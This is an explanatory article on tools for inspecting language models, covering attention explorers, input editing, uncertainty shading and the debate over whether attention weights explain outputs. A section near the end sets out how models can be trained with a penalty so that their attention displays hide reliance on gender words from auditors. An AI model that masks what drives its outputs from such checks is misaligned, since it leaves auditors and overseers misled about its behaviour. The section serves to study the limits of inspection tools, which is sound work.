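# Interactive tools for inspecting language model behaviour: attention views, input editing and uncertainty displays

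## What do these tools show, and what must one know to read them?

Interactive inspection tools let a person examine how a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produced a piece of text. A normal chat screen shows only the finished answer, not the words that nearly appeared instead or the parts of the prompt that mattered most. Designers have built three main kinds of tool to provide this missing information. An attention view displays numbers from inside the model that govern how much the computation for one word draws on other words. An input editor lets the user change the input text and compare the outputs. An uncertainty display colours each word of the answer according to how probable it was when the model produced it.

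One short prompt can illustrate all three tools. In *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, Vig (2019) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the words "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She". In GPT-2's continuation, she says she is not sure what the other person is talking about, so "She" is the nurse. An attention view of this prompt, opened at the right place in the model, shows a heavy line from "She" to "nurse". In an input editor, the user would replace "She" with "He" and run the model again. GPT-2 then writes that he asks her whether she ever had a heart attack, so "He" is the doctor. An uncertainty display would shade the words of the continuation, using darker shading for words to which GPT-2 gave a lower probability. Vig took the attention pattern and the two continuations together as a sign that the model may associate occupations with genders.

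### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

Before a language model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model also generates its output in tokens. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Data visualization empowers", which becomes "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". The split varies from model to model and can look odd. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that "Colosseum" becomes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The lines in an attention view run between tokens, so a line may well end at a fragment such as "em".

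The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. At the end it converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Every token in the vocabulary gets a positive probability of coming next, and the probabilities add up to 1. The software uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of 300 tokens therefore takes 300 runs.

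Temperature is a setting that makes the choice of tokens more or less random. The software divides all the scores by the temperature before it applies softmax. If three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the leading token has a probability of about 0.67 at a temperature of 1, 0.87 at 0.5 and 0.51 at 2. Temperature changes the gaps between the candidates' probabilities but not their order. In an example from Cho and colleagues, the token "visualize" leads with 73% at a low temperature but has only 22% at a high one, where the next four tokens have 19% to 21%. Anthropic's documentation links higher temperatures to more creative outputs, while Cho and colleagues complain that people too often take the setting for a "creativity" control when it merely reshapes a distribution. Other settings shorten the list of candidates before the software picks one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most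 probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities together exceed p.

Because of this random draw, the same prompt can give different answers on two runs, so if the answer changes after someone edits the input, the edit may not be the cause.

An uncertainty display usually starts from the log probability, the logarithm of the probability the model gave a token when producing it. A probability of 0.5 has a log probability of about −0.69, and 0.01 one of about −4.6; the closer to zero, the more probable the token was. Tools convert this number into colour in different ways, so readers need to check the legend before interpreting a colour. The workbench described in Berry's *LLMbench* (2026) gives a token with a probability of 0.65 a pale yellow background, because shading begins below roughly 70% and deepens through orange to red. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) has five tiers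 and would print the same token in light green, the colour of its second-highest tier. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) subtracts the probability from 1 and shades by the result, here 0.35, in a red that darkens as uncertainty grows. If a word has several tokens, it first averages their log probabilities.

Some of these tools also list the other tokens the model could have chosen. In one of Berry's examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced the 26th token of its answer with a probability of under 12%, and clicking that token shows the other candidates, several of them nearly as probable. A low probability may mean that the model had little information to draw on, but it may equally mean that several wordings would have worked.

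### The attention formula, layers and heads

Attention is the step at which the vector for one token takes in information from the vectors of others. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made it the core of the transformer, the design on which nearly all current language models rest. For every token the model computes three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query stands for what this token needs, the key for what a token has to offer, and the value for the information it passes on. That gloss is only an analogy, since all three are lists of numbers that the model learned to compute in training. The formula is

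attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q holds the queries of all tokens, one per row, and K and V hold the keys and values in the same way. The product QKᵀ contains a match score for every pair of tokens. Each score is the dot product of a query and a key, meaning that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the results added up. The model divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of a query, and applies softmax to turn each row into attention weights, which are numbers from 0 to 1 that add up to 1. Each weight measures how much one token's computation draws on another token. For each token, the model then multiplies every value by its weight and adds up the results.

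A reader can compute one row by hand. Suppose that queries and keys have 64 entries, as in the original transformer, so √d is 8, and that the token "She" can attend to only three tokens. The match scores are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Token that "She" draws on | Match score | Divided by 8 | e to that power | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 16 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| doctor | 8 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
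| question | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

Dividing each entry in the fourth column by the column's sum, 11.11, gives the weights. The new information for "She" is 0.67 times the value of "nurse", plus 0.24 times that of "doctor", plus 0.09 times that of "question". An attention view would draw three lines from "She" with thicknesses proportional to these weights.

Without the division by √d, the row would be useless, because softmax applied directly to 16, 8 and 0 gives "nurse" a weight of 0.9997 and leaves almost nothing for the rest. Vaswani and colleagues reasoned that longer vectors produce larger dot products, because the dot product has variance d if the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. They suspected that such extreme weights would leave the training procedure with almost no signal to learn from, so they divided by √d to bring the scores back to a moderate range.

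In models that write text, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The model enforces this by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. If each word and the full stop count as one token, the doctor and nurse prompt has nine tokens and its grid of weights has 81 cells, of which only 45 can be above zero. The first token can draw only on itself, so its weight is always 1. As Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Transparent AI*, older models such as BERT, which Google built to analyse text rather than write it, use attention in both directions, so their grids are full.

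A model repeats this computation many times for each input. Each layer contains many attention heads that work in parallel, and each head computes its own queries, keys and values, and therefore its own set of attention weights. The original transformer had six layers in each of its two halves, with eight heads per layer. BERT-Large has 24 layers of 16 heads, so a single input yields 384 separate grids. The heavy line from "She" to "nurse" came from one head in GPT-2, and another head given the same sentence may link each word to the one before it. Attention is harder to interpret from the second layer on, because the vector at "nurse" already contains information from the words around it, and a line to "nurse" is therefore a line to that mixture.

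### Three questions a user may have

Users of these tools may want to know what happened inside the model, what in the input caused the output, or whether they can trust the output. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled a bank of such questions for designers, with nine categories including "How", "Why", "What if" and "Performance", and matched many of them to methods that could answer them.

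Attention views show the weights the model used in its internal computation, so they involve no estimate that could be wrong. Lincroft and colleagues distinguish techniques that read a model's internal state, which show what the model represents, from techniques that alter the state and measure the effect, which show what the model uses. A plain attention view only reads the state, so nobody can tell from the line between "She" and "nurse" whether GPT-2 would have continued differently without that connection. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) lists several tools that also let users edit the attention weights.

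To find out what in the input caused the output, one has to change the input. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The model had labelled "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" as negative, and attribution scores, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed, pointed to "not" and "ultimate". The user can check that estimate with a counterfactual input, an edited version of the sentence. Deleting "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive. These edits give direct evidence about cause, at least for this sentence, but they don't show the steps between input and output.

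Uncertainty displays are meant to help users judge how far to trust an answer. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) treats communicating uncertainty as a separate approach from explanation. This distinction is right, because a warning that an answer is unreliable can be useful to someone who has no idea why it is unreliable. But a model's probabilities apply to individual tokens rather than to claims, so it can give every token of a false date a probability of 0.99.

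One program may combine all of these features. *TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026) presents a tool for computer code that colours each token by its probability, plots attention head by head, and lets the user swap a token in the middle of the output, for example "print" for "return", and have the model continue from there. Any such display may persuade users for the wrong reasons, because an explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Palikhe and colleagues call an explanation plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output.

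### Two meanings of judging a model accurately

Whether these tools work depends on what one counts as success. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reviews how researchers measure people's understanding of a model and separates abilities that are easy to confuse. One is predicting the model's output, which researchers call simulatability when the person has not seen the model's answer to that input. Another is telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. A person who lacks this ability may accept wrong outputs (overreliance) or reject right ones (underreliance).

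Being able to predict a model's output is separate from being able to spot its errors. If a classifier labels every review containing "not" as negative, a user who has worked this out can predict its label for "not bad at all" but may not notice that the label is wrong. Another user, who reads English well but knows nothing about the classifier, will see the error at once and still be unable to predict how it will label the next review.

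Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect these tools to help people more with predicting a model's answers than with spotting its errors. They write f(X) for the true answer to an input X and g(X) for the model's answer, so an error is a case where the two differ. Most explanations are derived from g alone. They can teach a person about g, but the person also needs some relevant knowledge of the task to see where g differs from f. An uncertainty display also assumes that the model's probabilities are low where its answers are wrong. This property is called calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. If the probabilities are poorly calibrated, the display can mislead even a careful reader.

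Which ability matters depends on who is inspecting the model. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers care most about a model's errors, because they want to fix them, while auditors have to check both its behaviour and its errors against the law. Doctors, judges and loan officers mainly want the right answer for the case in front of them. Liao and Vaughan also include people who build applications on someone else's model, often without access to its internals, and people who are affected by its outputs but never use it.

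Researchers remain the main audience for tools that show a model's internals, and Lincroft and colleagues note that most such tools assume a researcher's training. Other tools have widened the audience. Berry designed LLMbench for humanities scholars who do close readings of machine-written text, and *LLM-FACETS* is meant for auditors without a technical background. Transformer Explainer, which Cho and colleagues made for beginners, has drawn more than 490,000 users from over 200 countries. It runs GPT-2 in the browser, so its users are inspecting a small model from 2019 rather than the chatbot they talk to.

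## How do attention explorers work?

An attention explorer runs a model on a text, records the attention weights that the model's heads compute, and displays some of them. Even a small model computes far more weights than anyone could look at, so every explorer has to omit or merge most of them. Explorers differ mainly in which weights they show.

### BertViz and its three views

Vig released BertViz as open-source software in 2019, and several later tools reuse its visual designs or include it as a component. It has one view for individual attention heads, one for the whole model and one for a single attention calculation.

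The attention-head view prints the text in two columns and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens on the right that it draws information from. Each line's colour identifies its head. The user picks a layer and one or more heads, and can select a single token to show only its lines. Vig used this view on GPT-2 and found a head in which every token draws on the one before it, another that spreads its weight almost evenly over the preceding words, and others that link the items of a list or the parts of an acronym.

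The doctor and nurse example comes from this view. In the same head that links "She" to "nurse", "He" attends more to "doctor". Vig had GPT-2 pick the most probable token at every step, so the difference between the two continuations was not due to random sampling. Vig suggested that finding the source of a bias in this way could help developers control it. But the example covers only one of 144 heads and one pair of prompts.

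A user can find interesting heads in the model view, a grid of thumbnails with a row for each layer and a column for each head. The thumbnails are too small to show words, but they show the shape of each head's attention pattern. Vig and Belinkov (2019) explain in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* that horizontal stripes mean that tokens attend to themselves, and a triangle means that they all attend to the first token. In BERT, a cross-hatched thumbnail indicates a head that connects two input sentences, which is useful to someone studying how the model recognises paraphrases.

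The neuron view shows how a selected token's attention weights are calculated. It displays the token's query, the key of every token, their entry-by-entry products, the dot products and the final weights, with positive numbers in blue and negative ones in orange. Vig used it on a GPT-2 head whose weights decrease with distance. The queries were nearly identical for all tokens but the first, so the weights depended little on the content of the text, and a few entries in the products accounted for most of the decrease.

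Attention patterns in a single sentence can mislead. Vig and Belinkov measured GPT-2's heads over 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia and found that head 11 of layer 4 placed 42% of its attention on grammatically related words, the highest share of any head. But this head attends to the previous token whatever the text, and neighbouring words are grammatically related 42% of the time. It scored 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how much a head's pattern varies with the input. A user who sees only one sentence could well mistake it for a head that tracks grammar.

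They also found that 57% of all attention in GPT-2 went to the first token of the sentence, and over 97% in some heads. They interpreted this as the default when there is no relevant token for a head to attend to, called it null attention, and excluded it from their analysis. An explorer that draws every weight without adjustment will show the lines to the first token most prominently.

### exBERT and AttentionViz: patterns over many texts

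A line to a token shows where information came from but not what the information was. *exBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019) addresses this by adding a search to the attention view. The software first runs the model over a reference corpus with grammatical labels (*The Wizard of Oz* in the paper) and stores each token's vector. When the user selects a token, the software finds the 50 corpus tokens whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the selected token's vector, meaning that they point in the most similar direction. It shows these matches in their sentences and counts their labels in a histogram.

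In their example, they hid the word "escape" from BERT in "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city". After an early layer, the nearest matches for the hidden word were mostly punctuation marks and words like "the", which are the most common tokens in English. From layer 6 on, they were mostly verbs, and BERT's final candidates for the gap included "see", "hear" and "breathe".

The user can also search by the output of selected heads instead of the whole vector. In a search at layer 5 with all heads selected, the heads' attention pointed to the verb's direct object in 18 of the 50 matches, as "din" is the object of "escape". No single head did this, but heads 6 and 9 together roughly did, so someone clicking through the heads one at a time in BertViz would have missed the pattern.

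*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows attention across many sentences instead of one. It collects the queries and keys that a head computes for 200 sentences (about 10,000 vectors) and plots them all as points in one scatterplot. The plot is meant to place each query close to the keys with which it has a large dot product, so that closeness represents attention.

Raw queries and keys often form two separate clouds, which makes plotting them together useless. Yeh and colleagues bring the clouds together with two changes that don't affect any attention weight. First, they add the same vector v to all keys. This shifts every match score of a query q by the same amount, q · v, which cancels out in the softmax because the factor e^(q · v) appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Second, they multiply all queries by a number c and divide all keys by c, which leaves the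 dot products unchanged. They choose c so that distance tracks the dot product as closely as possible. A standard algorithm then reduces the points from 64 dimensions to two or three.

Distance between queries and keys tracked their dot product closely in BERT, with an average rank correlation of −0.938 (−1 would be perfect), and less closely in GPT-2, at −0.792. The tool shows plots of all 144 heads side by side, and some form recognisable shapes. A spiral in BERT indicates a head in which tokens attend to the next token, and overlapping queries and keys indicate one in which tokens attend to themselves or to copies of themselves.

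In these plots, a query may lie next to a key it cannot attend to, because the key belongs to a different sentence or, in GPT-2, to a later token. Flattening also distorts distances, and one researcher whom Yeh and colleagues interviewed asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" The plots leave out the value vectors.

### The problem of scale

A model with l layers and h heads per layer computes l × h × n² attention weights for a text of n tokens. Seo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *A Sentence-Level Visualization of Attention in Large Language Models*, illustrate the problem with a Wikipedia article of 2,233 tokens. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, that makes

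12 × 12 × 2,233² = 718,025,616 weights.

The attention weights would fill about 87 screens at 4K resolution if each took one pixel, and they take up 1.4 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. In a model that writes text, about half of them are zero, which leaves 359 million that are not. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of weights.

Their tool, SAVIS, merges tokens into sentences. The article has 50 sentences, so the display needs only 2,500 cells, each of which stands for about 287,000 weights on average. To fill a cell, SAVIS takes the maximum over layers for each pair of tokens, then the maximum over all token pairs that join the two sentences, and then the maximum over heads. Since a maximum of maxima is just the overall maximum, the score for sentences A and B is

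ISA(A, B) = the largest attention weight from any token in A to any token in B, in any head of any layer.

SAVIS draws inter-sentence attention (ISA) scores as a grid of dots, with stronger colour for higher scores. The user can hover over a dot to read its two sentences or open the pair in BertViz. In a user comparison by Seo and colleagues, people did best when they used SAVIS and BertViz together.

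The formula printed in the paper is slightly different and cannot be right. It maximises softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V, which includes the value vectors. Multiplying a weight by a value vector gives another vector, which cannot be shown on a colour scale from 0 to 1. Deleting the V fixes the formula. The error is probably only in the printed formula, because the scores in the examples all lie between 0 and 1, and the sample code passes the model's attention data straight into the calculation.

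Taking the maximum instead of the average changes which sentence pairs stand out, as a made-up case with four heads shows.

| Weights between two sentences, one per head | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The maximum ranks the first pair higher, while the average ranks the second higher. Seo and colleagues chose the maximum because heads specialise, and an average would hide a high weight in a specialised head. With 144 heads, a weight of 0.90 in one and zero in the rest averages 0.006. However, with the maximum, users cannot distinguish a link that one head made once from a link that the whole model made throughout. The maximum also favours long sentences, since they contain more token pairs and so more chances of a high weight.

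A more serious weakness is that heads with fixed attention patterns can dominate a maximum. If a model has heads like those in GPT-2 that put over 97% of their weight on the first token, the opening sentence will score close to 1 with nearly every other sentence. A head that always attends to the previous token similarly raises the scores between neighbouring sentences, because the first token of each sentence attends to the last token of the one before.

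In one of the paper's examples, the model Gemma 7B rated a public comment on government policy. Its rating, "The answer is 1", had an ISA of 1.0 with the sentence of reasoning just before it. Seo and colleagues concluded that the reasoning had influenced the rating. It may have, but a previous-token head would produce the same score for any two neighbouring sentences.

A newer tool, *MoEXViz* (Raman, Bajamal and Rawassizadeh, 2026), shrinks large matrices by averaging blocks of entries. It prints the original dimensions next to each picture, so users at least know how much the picture condenses. Averaging over blocks as large as those in SAVIS would make a single strong weight almost invisible.

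Some evidence supports grouping neighbouring tokens when displaying attention. *HISA* (2026) plots the attention of DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model, over a long coding task and finds that high weights tend to form unbroken spans of tokens that persist across several layers. But these spans often match blocks of code or mathematical formulas, so a tool that always groups by sentence may split them.

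### Tools that go beyond raw weights

Raw weights describe one layer at a time, but information passes through many layers before reaching the output. It can also bypass attention, because each layer adds its results to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simple remedy called attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020. It averages the heads in each layer, accounts for the part of the vector that passes through unchanged, and multiplies the resulting matrices together. If the third token's weight on the second is 0.6 in one layer, and the second token's weight on the first is 0.5 in the layer below, that route adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the third token's total weight on the first. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), tracing attention across layers matches other measures of a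 token's importance better than raw weights do.

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) draws the routes that information takes through a model. It represents the model as a graph in which each point is one token's vector at one layer and each connection is an operation that changes that vector. The tool works back from a prediction the user selects towards the input, keeping only the connections whose estimated importance exceeds a threshold. The user can click a connection to see which head was mainly responsible for it, and can raise the threshold to show fewer connections or lower it to show more. Tufanov and colleagues tested the tool on models with up to 30 billion parameters.

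The tool shows a contribution map next to each head's attention map. The two can differ because a token's effect depends on its value vector as well as its weight. Suppose "nurse" has a weight of 0.67 and a value vector of length 0.1, while "doctor" has a weight of 0.24 and a value vector of length 2. "Nurse" then adds a vector of length 0.067 and "doctor" adds one of length 0.48, although an attention view would draw the thicker line to "nurse". A head's contributions add up to its importance for the prediction, rather than to 1 as attention weights do, so a head that contributed little to the prediction looks pale.

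The graph also includes the feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that processes every token's vector separately after attention has mixed them. In one example, a small model called OPT-125m had to complete the final year of a war that began in 1732. The tool traced the choice of a later year to the feed-forward block in layer 10, which raised the probability of numbers above 32. An attention view could not have shown this block's effect. Attention views miss even more in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called "experts". Raman and colleagues point out that BertViz and similar tools do not show this routing. MoEXViz does, for instance by listing which 8 of the 64 experts in a layer of the model OLMoE handled a given token.

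*InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) uses a Sankey diagram, a chart in which the width of each band represents an amount. It starts at the top of the model and divides the flow at each step according to the lengths of the vectors being added. If attention adds a vector of length 1 to an existing vector of length 3, attention receives 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, of the flow, and the rest continues straight down. The tool then splits attention's share among the tokens by their attention weights, averaged over the heads in the layer, which makes a specialised head's pattern harder to see. Length is also a rough measure because it doesn't show whether the added vector supports or opposes the prediction.

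A second display in InTraVisTo translates the vector at every layer and position into the token it most resembles. Brunello and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to reverse the number 13843234, and it wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831. In the display, the missing 8 appeared in the output of a feed-forward block near the top of the model but did not persist to the end. In the Sankey diagram, this block had 1.7% of the flow and the other parts of its layer had at least 1.8%, a difference too small to explain much. An experiment was more informative. When they inserted the vector for 8 into the model's computation, the model wrote the correct digits, followed by an extra 3.

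*DeformAr* (Younes, 2025) compares a model before and after fine-tuning, the extra training that prepares it for a task, in this case labelling the names of people, places and organisations in Arabic and English. The tool calculates the cosine similarity between each head's attention weights in the two versions, averages it over the test sentences and colours a grid of layers and heads by the result. Low values mark the heads that fine-tuning changed, and BertViz panels show a sentence in both versions side by side. Younes calls each head's attention weights "attention scores" and uses "attention weights" for the learned parameters that produce the queries, keys and values.

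A browser demonstration of GPT-2 lets the user compare the attention a token receives with its effect on the model's predictions. When the user clicks a token, the program shows how much attention it receives from the point of prediction. The program also runs the model again with that token masked and compares the two sets of predictions. It marks in green the words that the token made more probable and in red those it made less probable. The user can then see when a token with a high attention weight barely changes the predictions.

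### Lines, grids, shading and graphs

| Encoding | Easy to see | Hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Lines between two copies of the text | which words one token draws on | anything in a long text, where lines cover one another |
| Matrix of coloured cells | the overall pattern, such as a diagonal, a stripe or a block | which words a cell connects |
| Shaded text | the weights of one token, in normal reading order | the weights of all the other tokens |
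| Scatterplot of queries and keys | the habits of a head over many texts | the exact weight between two tokens |
| Flow graph | routes through several layers | the connections that the tool removed |

Lines suit short texts. A sentence of 30 tokens produces 465 lines in a single GPT-2 head, and showing several heads multiplies that number. Yeh and colleagues considered a matrix for individual sentences but found lines more readable, and they let the user pick out one token at a time. Weights in a matrix cannot overlap, so Seo and colleagues could fit 50 sentences into one picture, but users have to trace each dot back to two sentences or hover over it. *Visual Attention Exploration in Vision-Based Mamba Models* (2025) mentions a radial layout that shows BERT layer by layer and makes it easier to compare two models.

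Filters affect what the user sees as much as the choice of encoding does. Yeh and colleagues draw attention lines on their scatterplots for only the two largest weights of each token, and InTraVisTo can keep just the strongest few connections. This works well for a head that concentrates on one or two tokens. But if a token spreads its weight evenly over 20 others, the two lines make its attention look focused when 90% of the weight is hidden.

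## Do attention weights explain the output, and do displays of them help users?

An attention view that shows every weight could still mislead users if the weights had little to do with the model's answer. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether the weights explain the answer. The dispute began with an older kind of model with only one set of attention weights, just before the output.

### Different weights, same prediction

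Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models that classify texts, answer questions about them, or decide whether one sentence follows from another. Most were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information forward. The network produces one vector per word, and a single attention step combines these into a weighted average from which the model computes its answer. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the answer, they should agree with other attribution scores, and different weights should produce different answers.

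For the first test they used two attribution scores. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in a word's input, and leave-one-out measures how far the output moves when a word is deleted. They compared each score's ranking of the words with the attention weights' ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For IMDb film reviews, the average τ between weights and gradients was 0.37. Ignoring ties, that means the two rankings agreed on the order of about 68% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. For posts about hockey and baseball, the average τ was only about 0.1. For simpler models that process each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both datasets.

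For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model and its word vectors fixed and replaced the attention weights. First they shuffled the weights at random, 100 times per text. Then they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", while the replacement weights highlighted "was". The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive with both sets of weights. They found many such cases in every dataset. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes, where a few words seem to identify the positive cases, and moving the weights off those words did change the prediction.

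The formula for the output shows how this can happen. Leaving out constants, the model computes

probability = σ(α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₙsₙ)

Here αᵢ is the weight of word i, sᵢ is the score its vector would produce alone, and σ converts any number into a probability. If every word in a review has a score of about −4.6, any set of weights gives a probability of about 0.01. Similar scores are plausible in a recurrent network because the vector at "was" already contains information from the words around it. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing was the cause, and models without it gave better results, which supports their explanation.

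### The reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted Jain and Wallace's first test but objected to the second. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them, so no trained model had produced the highlight on "was". They had also searched for alternative weights separately for each text. The classifier reduces an average IMDb review of 179 tokens to one number, so more than one set of weights probably gives that number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only one possible.

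They proposed four tests. One retrained the model with uniform weights to see whether the task needs attention at all. On news articles, F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, barely changed (0.964 to 0.960), but on the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped the news datasets because weights that a model does not need cannot explain much. Another test trained the same model eight times from different random starting points. The weights for diabetes notes labelled negative already varied a great deal between these runs, which makes Jain and Wallace's very different weights on the same notes less impressive.

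Next they trained a whole adversarial model, one that had to use a single set of parameters for all texts. Its training minimised

difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on making the weights differ. Such models do exist. They measured the difference in weights on a scale from 0 to about 0.69, the value for two sets of weights with no words in common. On IMDb, one adversarial model reached 0.615 with an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. On the diabetes task, a similar difference pulled F1 down to 0.690. In general, differences in weights cost more in changed predictions than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested.

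The last test used a simple model that sees each word without its neighbours and takes fixed attention weights. If the adversarial weights explained the output as well as the originals, the simple model should perform equally well with either set.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST film reviews | IMDb film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
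| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights gave the best F1 on three of the four tasks and were level with the adversarial ones on the fourth. So trained weights pick out words that matter for the task. This does not show that the original model relied on those words, because the scores measure how well a second model performed with the weights.

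The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a model's output depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their results should make anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" cautious. Someone using an attention view to find out why a model gave an answer needs a faithful explanation.

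Later work suggests that the choice of task mattered. For question answering and sentence-pair tasks, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not train the same kind of adversary to produce different weights. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that uniform weights badly damage a translation model, while random ones hardly affect text classification. Attention weights may therefore explain the output better on tasks where the model relies on them more.

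The debate has since moved to transformers. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal case against attention is mistaken. They filter out the components of the weights that have no effect and report that the rest plays a causal role in the output on tasks that require context. Some researchers still use attention weights as explanations without resolving the debate. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), for example, cites both sides and then treats the weights on the sentences of a legal case as a useful explanation.

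### Models trained to show misleading attention

An auditor might use an attention view to check whether a hiring model relies on gender. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how a developer could defeat this check. They chose a set of words to hide and added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = −λ log(1 − m)

where m is the share of attention on the hidden words. With λ at 1, the penalty is 4.6 if m is 0.99, 0.69 if m is 0.5, and 0.01 if m is 0.01. The model can therefore lower its penalty by moving attention elsewhere, whether or not it stops using the words.

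In one task, Pruthi and colleagues trained models to tell surgeons from other physicians by their short biographies. They removed most female surgeons and male non-surgeons from the data so that gender became a useful clue. An ordinary recurrent model put 50.3% of its attention on gender words such as "she" and "Mr", and was right 96.4% of the time. A model trained with the penalty for attending to these words put 0.08% of its attention on them and was equally accurate. Accuracy was 93.3% when the gender words were removed from the data.

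That gap is small, but a second task gives stronger evidence. Pruthi and colleagues labelled Wikipedia biographies as male or female solely by their pronouns. The penalty cut the attention on pronouns from 96.8% to less than a millionth of a percent, yet accuracy stayed at 100%, compared with only 63.3% for a model given no pronouns. The method also worked on BERT, even when they penalised the highest share of attention in any single head, which is what an auditor would look for when checking heads one by one. It did not always work. On a film review task with distracting sentences added, the recurrent model's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%.

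The models still used the pronouns despite the penalty. In the recurrent network, information about a pronoun passes to neighbouring words before the attention step. When Pruthi and colleagues set the pronouns' weights to exactly zero after training, this network still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly. A simpler model without this route dropped to about 50%. Training had lengthened its vectors for the pronouns so much that even a tiny weight had a large effect.

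They then showed three graduate students the biographies with words highlighted according to their attention weights. Each student judged 50 predictions per model. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the ordinary model's highlights, but none when they saw the misleading ones. They also rated how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions, from 1 to 4, and gave the ordinary highlights 3.00 and the misleading ones 2.67. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial weights also hid gender but scored only 1.00, because they usually fell on a single uninformative word. The misleading highlights were believable because they still covered relevant words such as "medicine".

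Only three students took part, but they agreed almost perfectly, and a drop from 66% to zero is hard to attribute to chance. The study shows that people's judgements followed the highlights, and that they had no way to tell a misleading display from an ordinary one. It doesn't show how often gender actually decided a prediction.

### Why a large weight can matter little

A token contributes its attention weight times its value vector, as in the earlier example of "nurse" and "doctor", so a long vector can make up for a small weight. Even a large difference in weights can mislead. A token with weight 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with weight 0.1 and a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5, more than five times as much.

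In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured how much the effect of an attention weight in BERT depends on the length of the vector it multiplies. They ran the model on 992 Wikipedia passages and multiplied each weight by the length of its vector. For most tokens the correction is moderate, because vector lengths within a head typically vary by about 22% around their average. In the most variable head, however, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

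The largest corrections concern tokens that carry little meaning. BERT puts heavy weights on the separator between two passages, and on full stops and commas. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens contribute little, because the higher the weight on them, the shorter the vector tends to be. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator and −0.06 for ordinary words. This explains why Clark and colleagues had earlier found that changing the weights on the separator hardly affected BERT's predictions. BERT also shortens the vectors of common words, but the weights don't show this.

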